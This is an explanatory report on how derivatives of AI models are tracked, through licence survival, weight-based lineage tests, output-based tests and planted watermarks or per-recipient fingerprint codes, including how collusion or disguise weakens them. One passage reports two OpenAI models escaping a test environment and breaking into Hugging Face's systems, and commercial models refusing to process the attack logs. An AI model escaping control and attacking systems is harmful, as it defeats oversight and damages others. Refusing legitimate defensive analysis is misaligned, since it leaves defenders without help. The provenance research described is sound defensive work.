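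More licence terms disappear when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models. They then analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. Developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of the links between a model and an application. Licences written specifically for AI models, which often prohibit particular uses, survived in only 0.4% of cases.

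A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), reports a 4.2% survival rate for such licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) tested a simpler obligation, keeping the model's copyright notice, and found that 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) met it.

These rates probably overstate how often developers break the rules. A program may contain only the model's name and fetch the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. Its author then distributes no weights, and may not have to reproduce the licence. But the model is just as hard to trace, because someone who reads only the application's licence will not learn which model it uses. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that owners who need others to comply with their terms also use contracts or gated access.

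### Copies outside the public record

The evidence so far covers only files and code posted on public websites. Other platforms, such as ModelScope, keep their own counts. File-sharing networks like the one that spread LLaMA have no central operator to count complete copies, and no count includes copies handed over on a disk.

Private fine-tunes may well outnumber public ones. Horwitz and colleagues write that private repositories in companies and laboratories contain many more models than public ones, but they do not measure this. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents has little reason to publish the result, and good reason not to if the documents are confidential.

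The public knows that Hugging Face has a local copy of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, because the company chose to talk about it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, reports that commercial American models refused to process the logs of the attack because the logs contained working attack code. Hugging Face instead used its copy of GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

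Models inside commercial products are also hard to see. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. Customers see only what the product does, and Jewitt and colleagues' method cannot find these models because it depends on public source code. The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work. To enforce such a ban, the government would need contractors to know and disclose which models their products contain, including any that came from a supplier under another name.

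### What a count can establish

A count of declared derivatives gives a lower bound on the number of public repositories descended from a model. If the declarations are true, at least 151,448 public repositories descended from Qwen in August 2026. The count leaves out repositories whose uploaders did not declare a base model, as well as all private derivatives. There are fewer distinct models than repositories, because some repositories contain duplicates or conversions.

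There is no comparable figure for holders. Qwen's 2,045 million downloads in 2026 do not represent two billion people, and nobody can say whether the number of holders is in the thousands or the millions. Someone who fine-tunes or converts a model has usually had a copy of it, so counting the accounts that published such versions would give a rough minimum. Most people who download a model probably never publish anything.

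For stolen weights, even the lower bound may be close to zero, because anyone who uploads a derivative has good reason to leave the parent field blank or name another model. People who fine-tune Qwen, by contrast, usually gain from naming it, since users search for models by family.

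## Can a derived model be recognised without a planted mark?

Training leaves traces in a model's weights, and many survive when somebody fine-tunes, quantises or merges the model. A lineage test checks these traces for evidence that one model's weights descend from another's. It can work even if the parent field is false or blank and the owner planted no signal before release. When investigators have the weights of both models and nobody has disguised the copy, the best tests make few or no errors on today's benchmarks. Tests that use only a model's answers are much less reliable.

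### Comparing the directions of the weights

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, so two developers who use the same design and data still end up with different weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model's finished weights and usually changes each of them only slightly.

To measure how much two models agree, an investigator writes the weights of a matrix as one long list (a vector) and does the same for the other model. The cosine similarity of the vectors *a* and *b* is

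$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

If a parent model has the weights (3, −1, 2) and a fine-tuned version has (3.1, −0.9, 2), the products of their matching weights add up to 9.3 + 0.9 + 4 = 14.2. The lengths of the two weight vectors multiply to about 14.21, and dividing 14.2 by this gives a cosine of 0.999. For the parent and a separately trained model with the weights (1, 3, −0.5), the products add up to −1, the lengths multiply to about 11.98, and the cosine is −0.08.

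Unrelated vectors of only three numbers often point in similar directions by chance. The typical cosine between two random vectors of *n* numbers is about 1/√*n*, which is 0.0014 for half a million weights. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine of 0.998 between a 4-bit version of the open model Mistral-7B and its 16-bit original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The first figure is close to 1 because rounding the weights to 4 bits introduces small errors that hardly change the vector's direction.

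Very long further training does lower the cosine. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with several known descendants. The cosine was 0.9985 for Vicuna, a chatbot whose developers had fine-tuned it on 370 million tokens, but 0.69 for CodeLlama, which Meta had trained on another 500 billion tokens. Li and colleagues counted CodeLlama as a descendant the method missed, although 0.69 is far higher than chance would produce.

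A cosine can also collapse if somebody rearranges the model. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, therefore search for the rotation that best lines up two models before comparing them. They start with the embedding tables, which hold one list of numbers for each token. If the models are related, the best rotation is close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering. They then estimate the probability *p* that unrelated models would line up so well:

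$$p \approx n! \times e^{-c^2/2}$$

Here *n* is the length of each token's list, and *c* measures how closely the best rotation matches a reordering, with a maximum of *n*. The factor *n*! accounts for the number of reorderings the search could have picked.

In one experiment, researchers discarded the embedding table of a small Qwen model (*n* = 896) and trained a new one with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the test found nothing significant. After 12 billion, *c* had reached 325.9. Half its square is about 53,100, and the natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,200, so *p* is roughly *e* to the power −47,900, or 10 to the power −20,800.

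Such a tiny number rules out coincidence if unrelated models line up at random, as the formula assumes. It does not rule out mislabelled files or faulty software. To test whether shared data could cause a match, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two sets of starting numbers on two datasets. Only models with the same starting numbers matched.

### Spread curves and singular values

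A test that needs less computation compares how widely the weights vary in each layer. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each of the four matrices (query, key, value and output) that control how a layer draws on earlier tokens when processing each token. A model with 40 layers gives 40 values for its query matrices, which form a curve from the first layer to the last. The researchers rescaled each model's curves to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. If one model had fewer layers, they stretched its curve to fit.

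These spread curves survive substantial changes to a model. They hardly changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and they stayed similar when Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts, a design with many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token.

But a curve reduces billions of weights to a few dozen points, and unrelated models can have similar curves. Most pairs of models that Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Li and colleagues found both false matches and missed ones when they trained small 12-layer models further. An unrelated model scored 0.950 after more training on children's stories, while a true descendant scored only 0.489 after more training on computer code. Yoon and colleagues advise caution with models below a billion parameters.

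The evidence on larger models is mixed. On a benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, spread curves classified 99.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.2% for a cosine-based method. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.996 for ten pairs of related Qwen models. But it also finds that spread curves give high scores to independently trained models, for which two other methods give scores near zero. An investigator can use the curves to find candidates, but needs another test to confirm them.

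Li and colleagues' own method, SeedPrint, relies on a trace of the random weights a model has before training. These weights give the model slight preferences for some outputs over others, and the preferences partly survive training. The researchers feed random input to two models and test whether their strongest preferences are correlated. The test identified CodeLlama as a descendant of Llama 2 (*p* = 0.002).

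Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches the vectors it multiplies. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

triples one direction and leaves the other alone, so its singular values are 3 and 1. If somebody swaps the two rows, no number stays where it was, and the cosine similarity with the original falls to 0. The singular values are still 3 and 1. Their spectrum, the list from largest to smallest, therefore helps with models that somebody has rearranged. Its weakness is that very different matrices can have similar spectra.

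| Signal | Usually survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Fine-tuning, quantisation | Very long further training, rearrangement |
| Spread curves | Fine-tuning, long further training, conversion to a mixture of experts | High scores for some unrelated models |
| Singular-value spectra | Fine-tuning, rearrangement | Less able to tell models apart |

### modelDNA

In July 2026 Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA, a free tool that combines these three signals with a fourth, the small vectors of scaling factors that models keep between layers. A user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, and the tool compares it with 37 reference models. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 GB, but modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 MB of it. This takes about two minutes and needs no GPU.

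From each matrix it samples, the tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights, about 524,000 in all. The matrix's role, layer and size determine the blocks' positions, so the tool reads the same positions in every model with the same layout. This sample is large enough to give a close estimate of the cosine for the whole matrix. A statistical formula then turns the four signals into a probability of descent. The tool reports a match if the probability is 0.90 or above and treats values between 0.50 and 0.90 as inconclusive.

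Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on models whose developers had documented the parent. They scored 13 derivatives against eight candidate parents, and modelDNA picked the right parent for all 13, each with a probability of at least 0.94. None of 107 pairs from different families reached 0.90. The highest score among them was 0.66, which counts as inconclusive.

The benchmark left out two harder derivatives. One was SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model built by stacking copies of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. modelDNA found no match for it, but Zhang and Goldstein traced it to Mistral and found that it consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. The other was a quantised copy in a format that modelDNA cannot unpack. The tool returned no verdict, though it ranked the true parent first.

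modelDNA can also estimate the proportions in a merge. Suppose that at one position the two parents have the weights 0.10 and 0.20 and the merged model has 0.14. If the merge is a simple average, the first parent contributed 60%, because 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. The tool looks for the proportions that best fit all the sampled positions together. The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of the same base and almost identical, so it first subtracts the base and works with what each fine-tune changed.

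Bin Adil and Aamir recovered proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for the three parents of Monarch-7B, a merged model whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents differed from the base model in almost the same way. In another merge, the proportions varied from layer to layer, and the recovered values for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones.

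The user has to supply a list of possible parents. If a true parent is missing, the tool spreads that parent's share over more distant relatives, and the proportions no longer describe the merge. An owner could use the method to measure how much of a leaked model went into a later merge, but only if the owner has the weights of the leaked model and of the other parents.

### Centred residual signatures

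Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its internals without changing its answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, August 2026) presents a test that common rearrangements do not affect.

Language models mostly consist of residual blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to its input. To calculate the correction, the block multiplies the input by one matrix, *W*<sub>in</sub>, and later multiplies the result by another, *W*<sub>out</sub>. Thakur and Khoury multiply these two matrices to get *M* = *W*<sub>out</sub>*W*<sub>in</sub>. Reordering the units between the two matrices does not change *M*.

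The products cannot yet show descent, because training gives all such models a common pattern. A large part of *M* is a multiple of the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When the researchers tried to judge descent from the strength of this pattern alone, they did worse than guessing. They therefore subtract it, which is the "centring" in the name:

$$E = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d} I$$

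Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *d* is the number of rows. For example, if

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{then} \quad E = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

because the diagonal adds up to −4, and dividing by 2 gives −2, which the formula subtracts from each diagonal entry. The lineage score is the cosine similarity of the remainders *E* in corresponding blocks of the two models, averaged over all blocks.

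Thakur and Khoury tested 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters each. In both sets every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The language models gave these averages:

| Second model in the pair | Average lineage score |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 0.999 |
| Copy with a LoRA adapter merged in | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.980 |
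| Copy with 30–70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
| Model distilled from the first | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |

They then compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models. Its three known descendants scored 0.996 (Vicuna), 0.995 (Meta's chat version) and 0.336 (CodeLlama). The highest score among the seven independently trained models was 0.0004, according to the paper's table. The text contradicts the table by putting all seven below 0.00005, but both figures are far below CodeLlama's score.

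Plain cosine similarity separated the undisguised models as well as the researchers' own score did. But when the researchers rearranged the internals of fine-tuned models from four families, the cosine method lost more than 93% of its signal, while their score did not change. Their test requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width, and it cannot show which came first.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

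Yoon and colleagues developed their spread curves during a public accusation. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub, claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations between the two models' curves averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output.

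Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder reported that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

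A correlation of 0.927 means little without knowing how unrelated models score. Yoon and colleagues compared all 66 pairs among twelve models, and the Pangu–Qwen pair stood out clearly from the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7. But 66 pairs that reuse the same twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models exceed 0.9, especially when their designs are similar. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the unrelated pair that scored 0.950 shared a design. Both models were first trained on the same web text, though one was then trained further on children's stories. Those models were tiny, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a high correlation can arise without copied weights.

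HonestAGI's second piece of evidence was in Huawei's published code, which still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code according to the relevant standards. The line is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but it doesn't show that Huawei copied the weights, because a company can run its own weights with somebody else's code.

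The score was a good reason to investigate but too weak to settle the matter. Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could have followed up by comparing the weights directly. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Pangu Pro MoE, whose origin they described as unclear. Proof of descent would have contradicted Huawei's account of the training, but it would not have shown that Huawei broke Alibaba's licence.

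### When only the outputs are available

An outsider cannot read the weights of a model that runs behind an API, but can ask it questions. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, gave each model 128 short beginnings of texts, collected 32 continuations of each, and kept the first four characters. They then compared how often two models continued a text in the same way:

$$S = \frac{\sum P_1 P_2}{\sqrt{\sum P_1^2 \, \sum P_2^2}}$$

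*P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of each model's answers that begin with a given set of characters, and the sums run over all beginnings and continuations. This is the cosine similarity again, with answer frequencies in place of weights.

The method takes 4,096 short queries per model. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models and recovered most of the known families. They also correctly reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral descendants. But the method mixed the older OPT and Pythia families with some Falcon models, probably because their developers had used versions of the same collection of web pages. Chat services also make the comparison harder because they add their own text to the user's prompt.

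Similar training data can make models look related even when neither was derived from the other. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models in terms of tokens instead of weights, and the category of models it found most similar shared no parameters. Pairs of Pythia models trained on identical data scored up to 0.51, while unrelated models averaged 0.22.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports a test of 165 hosted models using only the first token of each answer. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error are equally common, the test accepts 7.3% of false identity claims and rejects 7.3% of true ones. Writer markets palmyra-x5 as its own model, but the test measured a distance of 0.141 between palmyra-x5 and an open Qwen model, and two samples from the same model typically differ by 0.140. This is strong grounds for asking Writer about the model's origin, but with an error rate of 7.3% it is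 not proof. The test also failed to recognise a Llama 3.3 derivative that Nvidia had trained so heavily that its answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model.

Some services also report the probability the model assigns to a given text, which is more informative than the answers alone. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (November 2026) used these probabilities in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* to work out which models were derived from which. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it assigns to the training examples, and models later derived from it partly retain that increase.

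Suppose someone fine-tunes model A on mathematics to make B, and then fine-tunes B on translation to make C. Compared with B, C has improved only on translation. Compared with A, it has improved on both. TRACE-Edge, the researchers' method, scores each possible parent as follows:

$$s = \delta_1 - \max(\delta_2, |\delta_{min}|)$$

*δ*<sub>1</sub> and *δ*<sub>2</sub> are the largest and second-largest changes in average log-likelihood across the tasks, and *δ*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest, which may be negative. If C gains 0.8 on translation and 0.05 on mathematics relative to B, then B scores 0.75 as its parent. If C gains 0.8 and 0.6 relative to A, then A scores 0.2. TRACE-Edge then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

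On 25 trees the researchers built, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74% of models when they probed with the fine-tuning examples, and for 56% when they used other examples of the same kind. Random guessing would get about 17% on most of these trees. On trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge without the training examples got 23%, less than the 33% from always naming the original model. A method that compared weights found every parent–child link in all the trees but did not identify which model was the parent.

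The researchers also assumed that the investigator knows the original model, has every model in the tree and knows all the tasks. A company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model may know all this because it supplied the data, but someone investigating a stolen model usually will not.

### False matches in a large search

A developer looking for copies of a leaked model might want to test every repository on Hugging Face, so even a very small false-positive rate would matter. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches in 107 pairs, but a test with a small false-positive rate could also produce that result by luck. If the rate is *q*, the chance of no false matches in 107 independent pairs is (1 − *q*)<sup>107</sup>. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 2.8%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to that level at 95% confidence.

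If the developer compared the leaked model once with each of Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories, a false-positive rate of 2.8% would produce about 81,000 false matches. If the site also held 100 real derivatives and the test found them all, only about one match in 800 would be real.

The 81,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be far lower. Many repositories hold image or speech models, or models with a different layout, which the tool can rule out before comparing weights. But the 107 pairs reuse the same few models, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent pairs would. Bin Adil and Aamir would need to test about 300,000 independent pairs without an error to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, which would still mean up to 29 false matches.

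Other tests face the same problem. Li and colleagues report a match when *p* is below 0.01, so even if their statistics are exactly right, their test would wrongly match about 1% of unrelated models, or 29,000 of the 2.9 million. Thakur and Khoury report a match when a model scores higher than all seven unrelated models they have tried. An eighth unrelated model would score highest by chance one time in eight, so the formal error rate could be as high as 12.5%. The size of the gap in their results suggests that the real rate is much lower, but seven models are too few to establish this.

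A practical approach is to test in two stages. A quick tool such as modelDNA can list candidates, and a slower comparison of the full weights can check each one. Screening 2.9 million models at two minutes each would take one computer about 11 years, or a hundred computers about 40 days. If the random-alignment assumption holds, Zhang and Goldstein's test with a threshold of *p* = 10<sup>−10</sup> should produce practically no chance matches among that many models. People would still have to investigate the matches, since many will be lawful derivatives of the same public base.

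### Copies that lineage tests miss

Because distillation copies no weights, no test of weights can connect a distilled model to the one it imitates. Thakur and Khoury found scores of about 0.002 for distilled models, even though the models had learned to behave more like their teachers. If others distil a company's closed model through fake accounts, the company must rely for evidence on its access logs or on similarities in behaviour, which can also come from shared training data.

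Deliberate disguise weakens some signals more than others, and combining several signals makes it harder to defeat them all. Disguise can also make the stolen model perform worse. In one experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury altered copies to escape their own test. Lowering the score to the detection threshold reduced the model's performance by only 1.5%, but getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. They do not claim that their test would withstand other kinds of attack, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that an attacker who has the resources for extensive retraining is beyond what modelDNA can handle.

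Investigators also need the original model, or a fingerprint of it, to compare with the suspect model. Anyone can download Llama or Qwen, but only the owner of a closed model has the original weights, so the owner must run the test or trust somebody else with the weights or a fingerprint of them. Investigators need access to the suspect model too. If a thief runs a stolen model privately, without publishing the weights or offering it as a service, outsiders have nothing to test.

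## Can marks planted in advance show where a copy came from?

A planted mark is a signal that the owner puts into a model before sharing it. If every copy carries the same mark, the owner can use it to prove that a suspicious model is theirs. If each recipient's copy carries a different mark, the owner can also identify whose copy leaked. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, point out that a vendor with only proof of ownership can't hold anyone responsible, because the proof would be the same whichever customer had leaked the model.

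Owners can mark copies individually only if they choose who receives them, as in a gated release or when Mistral shared the watermarked miqu model with a few customers. In an open release, everyone downloads the same file.

Planting a mark has drawbacks that a lineage test avoids. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the owner has to alter the model, which takes computing power and may make the model worse, and cannot mark copies already in circulation. But a planted mark can carry information that training would never leave by itself, such as a customer number. Many researchers call planted marks "fingerprints", although *SoK*, a survey of lineage tests that describes planted marks only for contrast, reserves that word for traces that nobody planted.

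### Secret questions and answers

An owner can train a model to give unusual answers to questions that only the owner knows. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They had a language model write ordinary-looking English questions, each 16 tokens long. Memorising random strings would affect the model's other answers less, but a thief who hosts the model could filter out such strings because real customers don't type them.

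The planted answer has to be unusual enough to serve as evidence, but plausible enough that learning it does not distort the model. The researchers rank all possible first tokens of an answer by the probability that the unmarked model gives them. They skip the top tokens that together make up 80% of the probability, then pick one of the next three at random. A model asked for the official language of Germany would normally answer "German", and the planted answer might be "Deutsch". The unmarked model gave the planted answers an average probability of 1.4%.

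The owner then fine-tunes the model on these pairs of questions and answers. To protect its other abilities, Nasery and colleagues mixed in text that the original model had written. After each training step they also pulled the weights most of the way back to their original values:

$$w_{next} = 0.25 \, w_{trained} + 0.75 \, w_{original}$$

To check a suspicious model, the owner needs only API access. They ask the secret questions and count how many answers match. If *m* of *M* answers match, the probability that an unrelated model would do so well is at most

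$$e^{-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2}$$

where *k* is the number of tokens from which the owner drew each answer, in this case three. An unrelated model cannot match more than a third of the answers on average, because it has no way of knowing which of the three tokens the owner drew. If 60 of 100 answers match, the formula gives *e* to the power −14.2, or less than one in a million.

Owners need many questions because each one may work only once. After an owner reveals a question to prove a claim, other hosts can block it. Earlier schemes planted up to about 100 question-answer pairs. When Nasery and colleagues combined English questions with completely random answers, the model became much worse beyond 256 pairs. With their own way of choosing answers, they planted 24,576 pairs without a significant drop in benchmark scores.

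### Marks written into the weights

An owner who can obtain a suspicious model's weights can look for a mark in them. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, June 2026) presents such a mark for models that one developer fine-tunes and passes to another, who fine-tunes them again. Each contributor adds a mark and can later check for it with a private key, without the original model or anyone else's key.

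For each bit of the mark, the key determines a group of weights and gives every weight *w* in the group a coefficient *φ* of either +1 or −1. The contributor adds up the products:

$$z = \sum_i \phi_i w_i$$

A positive sum stands for a 1 and a negative sum for a 0. If the sum has the right sign and is at least 0.5 away from zero, the contributor leaves the weights unchanged. Otherwise, they spread the missing amount evenly over the weights in the group.

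Suppose a group has the weights 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, with the coefficients +1, +1 and −1. The sum is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which stands for a 0. To store a 1, the contributor has to raise the sum by 0.7, to 0.5, by changing each weight by about 0.233. The weights become 0.433, 0.133 and 0.067. In a larger group, each weight would have to change less.

LineageMark alters weights that matter to the model's output but sit in parts of the model that noise and compression hardly disturb. The contributor finds these weights by first running sample texts through the model. The contributor also writes each bit of the mark into several matrices and, when reading the mark, combines the results from them, giving larger sums more influence. A bit can therefore survive even if fine-tuning has flipped it in some places.

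Zhang and colleagues tested LineageMark on three models from Meta's older OPT family, the largest of which has 1.3 billion parameters. The original developer added a 32-bit mark, then three more contributors in turn fine-tuned all the weights and added their own marks. The researchers ran this chain on medical, legal and mathematical texts, and could read every bit of every mark at every stage. With EmMark, an earlier method, they recovered only 43.75% of the first mark's bits after one round of medical fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing. The LineageMark marks did little harm to the smallest model, whose average score on three general benchmarks went from 47.5% to 47.3% over the whole medical chain.

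In further tests, the researchers put 12 contributors' marks into one model and, separately, planted a 512-bit mark. They recovered all the bits in both cases. LineageMark takes longer to apply to larger models, mainly because of the search for suitable weights, which took 84 seconds for the smallest model and 734 seconds for the largest.

Zhang and colleagues accept a claim if at least 75% of the bits match, which for a 32-bit mark means 24 bits. They tried 50 wrong keys against each of four marks, and one of the 200 attempts passed. That is about what chance would produce, since 32 random bits have a 0.35% probability of matching a given mark in at least 24 places. At that rate, a developer who tested the keys of 1,000 innocent people would expect three or four false matches. A longer mark solves the problem, because the probability of a 75% match for 512 random bits is below one in 10<sup>27</sup>.

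The marks in a model show whose versions it has passed through, but not in what order. If the owner can read the first three contributors' marks but not the fourth's, the copy probably left the chain before the fourth contributor marked it. This inference depends on every contributor adding a mark, but one who means to pass the model on secretly has no reason to do so.

### A different label for each recipient

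A developer that hands out copies directly can add the marks itself. A label of *n* bits distinguishes 2<sup>*n*</sup> recipients, so ten bits give 1,024 labels, enough for 1,000 recipients if none of them cooperate with each other. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used 28 bits, enough for more than 268 million copies.

Training a separate model for every customer would be too expensive, so MarkBoard trains 28 small add-on modules, each in a marked and an unmarked version. To make a customer's copy, the owner picks the version of each module that matches the customer's label, which requires no further training. The owner can later read the label through an API by sending 28 secret inputs, each of which triggers an unusual response if the corresponding module is marked.

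Short labels fail when recipients pool their copies. *AquaLoRA* (2024) reports that averaging the weights of two marked image generators nearly always preserved the bits that matched in both labels. Bits that differed came out as 0 or 1 with roughly equal probability.

Two random ten-bit labels differ in five places on average, so a blend of two copies with such labels could carry any of 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 labels, only two of which belong to the culprits. If 1,000 of the 1,024 labels are in use, an owner who trusted the result would accuse an innocent recipient more than nine times out of ten. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found this weakness to be widespread in current methods for image generators. It proposes making copies that stop working properly when blended.

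### Tardos's code

In 2003 the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that can expose at least one member of a group who have pooled their copies. For each position in the code, the owner secretly draws a probability, such as 10%, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. The number of positions needed is

$$m = 100 \, c^2 \left\lceil \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

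Here *c* is the largest number of cooperating recipients the owner wants to guard against, *ε* is the probability of accusing a given innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. For three cooperating recipients and a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation, the logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits. If nobody cooperated, ten bits would be enough to tell 1,000 recipients apart. With the longer code, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient among those 1,000 is about one in 1,000.

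Later researchers found shorter versions, so 12,600 bits is more than the minimum. But the length still grows with the square of the group's size, so guarding against six people takes about four times as many bits as guarding against three.

To find a culprit, the owner compares the leaked copy with every recipient's code and keeps a score. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, applied a later version of the code to neural networks. If *p* is the probability with which the owner handed out the symbol found in the leaked copy, the score changes as follows:

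$$\text{match: } +\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad \text{no match: } -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

A recipient gains 3 points for matching a symbol that only 10% of recipients received, and loses a third of a point for not matching it. Innocent recipients match 10% of the time, so their gains and losses cancel out on average (0.1 × 3 = 0.9 × ⅓). The culprits match more often because the symbols came from their copies, so over many positions their scores rise above everyone else's.

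Tardos's guarantee assumes that the culprits cannot change a position at which all their copies agree. That assumption may not hold for neural networks. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González warn that a merged model may answer a secret question in a way that none of the original copies would. They also note that one thief can obtain several copies by posing as several clients, so an owner should not rule out collusion just because the clients seem unconnected.

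Their own experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with up to 1,000 secret images as the code's positions. They identified culprits even when those culprits had altered the merged network further.

### Capacity and resistance to collusion

No published scheme discussed here has been shown, in a language model, both to hold a 12,600-bit code and to resist three recipients who pool their copies. The secret questions of Nasery and colleagues come closest. Their 24,576 pairs are more than enough for the code if the presence or absence of each pair counts as one bit, but Nasery and colleagues tested collusion separately, in a simulation with 2,048 copies and smaller sets of pairs.

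In the simulation, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving each pair, so with 2,048 pairs, a copy would carry about 498. Suppose three recipients run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. The chance that all three carry a given pair is 0.243<sup>3</sup>, or 1.4%, so about 29 pairs would still produce the planted answer. Each of their copies carries all 29, while an innocent recipient's copy carries only about seven. Nasery and colleagues also tried majority voting, minority voting and the best strategy they could find for the culprits. With more than 2,048 pairs, they identified a culprit almost every time.

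Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of pairs that the researchers proved sufficient for a group of *K* recipients is proportional to 2<sup>*K*</sup>*K*<sup>*K*+1</sup>, so it is about 770 times as large for five recipients as for three. Nasery and colleagues think large groups are unlikely because running five models costs five times as much as running one. That argument does not apply to recipients who average their weights, because they end up with a single model. The researchers also left open what happens if the culprits both pool and fine-tune their copies.

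Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González also marked copies in a way that an owner can check by inspecting the leaked weights. They gave each recipient one of 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions and trained one layer of that recipient's copy to point partly along it. In theory, if *c* recipients average their copies, each of their directions will appear with strength 1/√*c*, or 0.58 for three people, while every innocent recipient's will stay near zero. The owner could then identify all the culprits if they contributed equally and did nothing else to the model. The marked layer had 73,728 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model.

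Liu and colleagues use a Tardos-style code in mixture-of-experts language models, where a component called a router decides which sub-networks process each token. They train the adapters once, with one for each possible symbol at each position in the code. The owner merges the adapters for a recipient's code into the weights, and a secret trigger then makes the router choose sub-networks that represent the code. The researchers identified the right recipient from the weights in up to 100% of cases, and from the output probabilities in at least 98.8%.

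They also report that the code withstands weight averaging by groups up to a certain size, which depends on the set of codes and the number of licensees. Liu and colleagues' example code has eight positions with six possible symbols each, equivalent to about 21 bits. Codes of that length can tell many customers apart, but they are far shorter than Tardos's formula requires.

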